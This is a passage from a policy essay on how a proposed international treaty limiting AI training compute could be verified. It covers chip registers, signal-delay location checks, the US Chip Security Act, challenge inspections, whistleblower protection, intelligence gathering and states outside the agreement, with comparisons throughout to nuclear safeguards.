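Comprehensive safeguards require a state to declare all its nuclear material, and the draft would impose a similar duty for chips. Within 120 days, each member would submit a register of its clusters, listing their locations, chip types, quantities, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. This rule would stop an operator from writing off 8,000 chips as scrap and moving them elsewhere, which is the equivalent of recording diverted plutonium as waste.

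An appendix gives a more gradual schedule for finding the clusters. The times in the table assume that the chips run at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Other estimates use 16-bit arithmetic, which would make these times longer.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
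| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time the cluster could complete a forbidden run. The biggest clusters could finish one on the first morning, so inspectors would have to be in place before the agreement took effect. An owner could also combine several small clusters during the months when authorities were still looking for them.

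Monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a declared cluster, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft's closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years it let American and Soviet inspectors wait at the gates of each other's designated missile factories, where they could weigh large vehicles coming out and X-ray some of them.

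The main objection is that millions of chips left the factory before any register existed. Scher and colleagues would look for these through sales records, interviews with technicians and payments to owners who hand over their chips, including broken ones. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total, so old chips will still matter even when new ones greatly outnumber them.

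### Whether a register would make audits sufficient

If a chip register were complete, no cluster would be hidden, and auditors who checked the declared sites thoroughly would have checked everything. This is the best argument for tracking chips, and Shavit's 2023 inspection scheme relied on it.

Chips also age, which helps the people counting them. If a hidden stock of 200,000 chips lost a fifth of its remaining chips each year and the owner could not replace them, about 66,000 would remain after five years. Plutonium separated at Trombay in the 1960s, by contrast, is still almost entirely plutonium.

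The difficulty is that the register would have to be nearly complete. It would have to account for more than 99.984% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to leave fewer missing than the 3,200 that can exceed the EU's threshold in 90 days. About 320 could break MIRI's ban, so the register would have to account for more than 99.998% to rule that out. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers alone had taken about 3% to China. These standards are strict because they treat the missing chips as if they were all in one cluster, and chips scattered among hundreds of unconnected owners are much less dangerous. But an auditor who knew only how many chips were missing could not tell whether they were scattered.

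Better training methods could also outweigh the failure of old chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A hidden stock that lost a fifth of its chips each year would still gain in what it could train:

0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much each year

That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

There is therefore a strong case that hidden capacity will determine whether verification works. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that developers will be able to train a model across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency and that methods will improve quickly, so the rules must also cover small data centres. On these assumptions, it judges that governments could not verify rules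 on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

How complete a register needs to be depends on the agreement's terms. Daley considers a bargain in which the United States and China only warn each other of large training runs and both continue developing AI. A few thousand missing chips would matter little there, because their owner could not do much compared with the declared projects. A good register with audits might well be enough. Under a permanent ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same missing chips could defeat the agreement's purpose, and audits of the registered chips would not reveal them.

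### Location checks and American law

A register records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. The nuclear counterparts are the seals and cameras that show whether material has left a store. One method for chips uses the speed of signals. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange:

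greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply over fibre within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 100 kilometres away. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, so it could not pass for a chip in Kuala Lumpur. To defeat the check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from a device in Kuala Lumpur.

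The United States is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make companies track the location of advanced AI chips shipped abroad or monitor their inventories. A House committee approved the bill in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The defence bill had still not been released the next day, so the tracking requirement was not yet law.

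The Act may not require signal checks for every chip. The July version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also allow on-site audits, or certificates from US-based companies that keep secure control of their chips. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August applies the requirement to chips before they are exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Act would therefore not create a register of chips in the United States, and it would do little about those already smuggled into China.

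The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, but its later actions support it. On 30 November the company announced that cloud start-ups outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

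The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if each counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents, 100,000 chips would be only slightly more than 1% of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. The software can therefore show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but it cannot distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the next town.

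Critics also fear that tracking would put a back door or an off switch into every chip. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the American bill, replies that the bill does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip's function. That answers the objection to the bill but not to MIRI's draft, which lists remote deactivation among its possible tools.

A location check cannot reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit this. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centres need an American licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores 15,824 on the usual export-control scale, so the limit is about 760 H100s.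 Officials need customer records as well as chip locations to enforce the limit.

### Inspections of suspected sites

The IAEA can ask to visit places a state has not declared, as it did in North Korea in 1993, but it cannot force a government to agree. MIRI's draft takes its inspection procedure mainly from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member with credible evidence could request an inspection, and if the Executive Council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it.

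A day is long enough to erase files but probably not to empty a large cluster. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the owner would have to move some 160 tonnes of equipment past the people watching the gates.

The draft's voting rule is a greater weakness. The Council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it, although no member is known to have requested one. That rule would be hard to copy in a council of two. Adding members would make it workable, but the United States and China would then have to accept that others could outvote them.

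The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, to prevent harassment. If a satellite search flagged a thousand suspicious buildings and only one held a hidden cluster, a year's 20 inspections, chosen at random, would have a 2% chance of finding it. Inspections are therefore useful for confirming good evidence but are a poor substitute for it. Scher and colleagues expect that evidence to come mainly from governments and informants.

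### Whistleblowers and national intelligence

Insiders have exposed nuclear secrets at great personal risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret plant at Dimona, and he spent 18 years in prison for it. Scher and colleagues observe that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards would protect an informant like him from his own government. Their draft would forbid retaliation against informants and their families, cancel any contract that required silence, and commit members to offering asylum.

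A narrower American proposal, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would reward and protect people who report breaches of export controls, according to Congress Docket's summary. Senator Warner's office (2026) says the Senate passed the bill in May 2026. It could help expose smugglers, but it would not oblige anyone to disclose a cluster.

Governments may regard protection for informants as an invitation to treason, especially if it includes payment. Scher and colleagues recognise this risk and leave payment out of their draft. They argue that people working on a secret project may fear the technology and need only a safe way to report the project. Such a report seems more likely in large projects than in small ones. If each worker had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 workers would face a 63% risk of exposure that year,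 and one with 50 workers a 5% risk.

National intelligence agencies can look for hidden clusters without anyone's consent. The IAEA already depends on their tips, and the draft gives them a formal role. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or conceal violations from them. Harack and colleagues consider such methods useful for tracking broad trends in a country's investment in chips and power, but of limited use for learning what the chips compute.

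Intelligence agencies miss things and have interests of their own. They largely missed Iraq's enrichment programme, and in India's case nobody examined the relevant photographs. An agency may also withhold evidence to protect a source. Running two efforts reduces the risk that a violation will stay hidden because one agency made a mistake or withheld evidence. This helps smaller members less, because they would have to trust the American and Chinese governments. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it received to those two governments, including the records of French or Brazilian companies.

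### The secrecy objection

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

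Daley uses this history to argue that disclosure could prevent an AI agreement too. To check a training run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The same information could reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing in a crisis, which buildings are used for military work and how a company organises its most valuable process. The risk is greater because an adversary could store the records and extract more from them later with more capable AI.

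According to Daley, these fears can reinforce themselves. When a government restricts access to protect its secrets, it leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite those doubts and demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the first government more anxious about its secrets. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

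The strongest version of this position is that governments will reject any inspection intrusive enough to work. MIRI's draft gives them another reason to refuse, because a register of clusters could also be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips into known facilities would make them easier to disable if a member broke the agreement. After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, a government could reasonably worry about this.

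Daley does not go that far. The article proposes that monitoring systems separate the finding on compliance from all other data, and let the inspected country check what information left the site. It also recommends testing monitoring systems jointly before negotiating positions harden, as seismologists did over two decades for a later test-ban treaty. Daley thinks governments would have to work much faster on AI.

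Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, although they too assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They propose placing simple verification devices in data centres and building a separate facility that both sides have checked. Computers there could test confidential records without showing them to either government. Daley replies to such proposals that researchers have so far measured and reduced leakage only in a few small tasks, which does not prove that a complete system would withstand a hostile state.

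Secrecy is a stronger objection to monitoring what chips do than to searching for hidden clusters. To clear a suspected warehouse, inspectors need to learn only whether it contains a large number of AI chips, which the racks and cooling equipment would make obvious. At a military data centre, finding chips would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing, which is what the host most wants to hide. The 1963 treaty suggests that governments might exempt such places. They would then be like the Trombay plant, known to everyone but closed to inspectors.

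### States outside the agreement

All these remedies except intelligence gathering depend on someone's consent. A state that never signs an agreement has no duty to declare its chips or admit inspectors, and it can imprison an informant whom other countries have promised to protect. Intelligence agencies can watch such a state, as they watched India, but they cannot require it to explain what they see.

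Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their draft would deny non-members AI chips and the machines to make them unless the technical body approved. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could use cyberattacks or military strikes against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its clusters.

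Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country and to suppress dangerous projects in the rest. The coalition would have considerable leverage while so few companies can make advanced chips. But even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, four states outside it have nuclear weapons. Because Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence as intolerable, their coalition would have to do better than that treaty has.

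Force is also a poor substitute for inspection, because a government must know what to attack and be willing to attack it. The United States knew where the Trombay plant was, yet the State Department favoured only a mild response to an Indian test. Countries outside the regime do not always stay isolated either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India an exemption in 2008.

Export conditions can apply to a state that refuses a treaty, but they cover only the goods it buys. In this respect the Chip Security Act resembles item-specific safeguards. A country could let American officials confirm the location of every Nvidia chip it had imported while training its most powerful models on chips from its own factories. The American records could be exact and still miss that training, just as the IAEA's exact records at Tarapur did not cover the CIRUS reactor.
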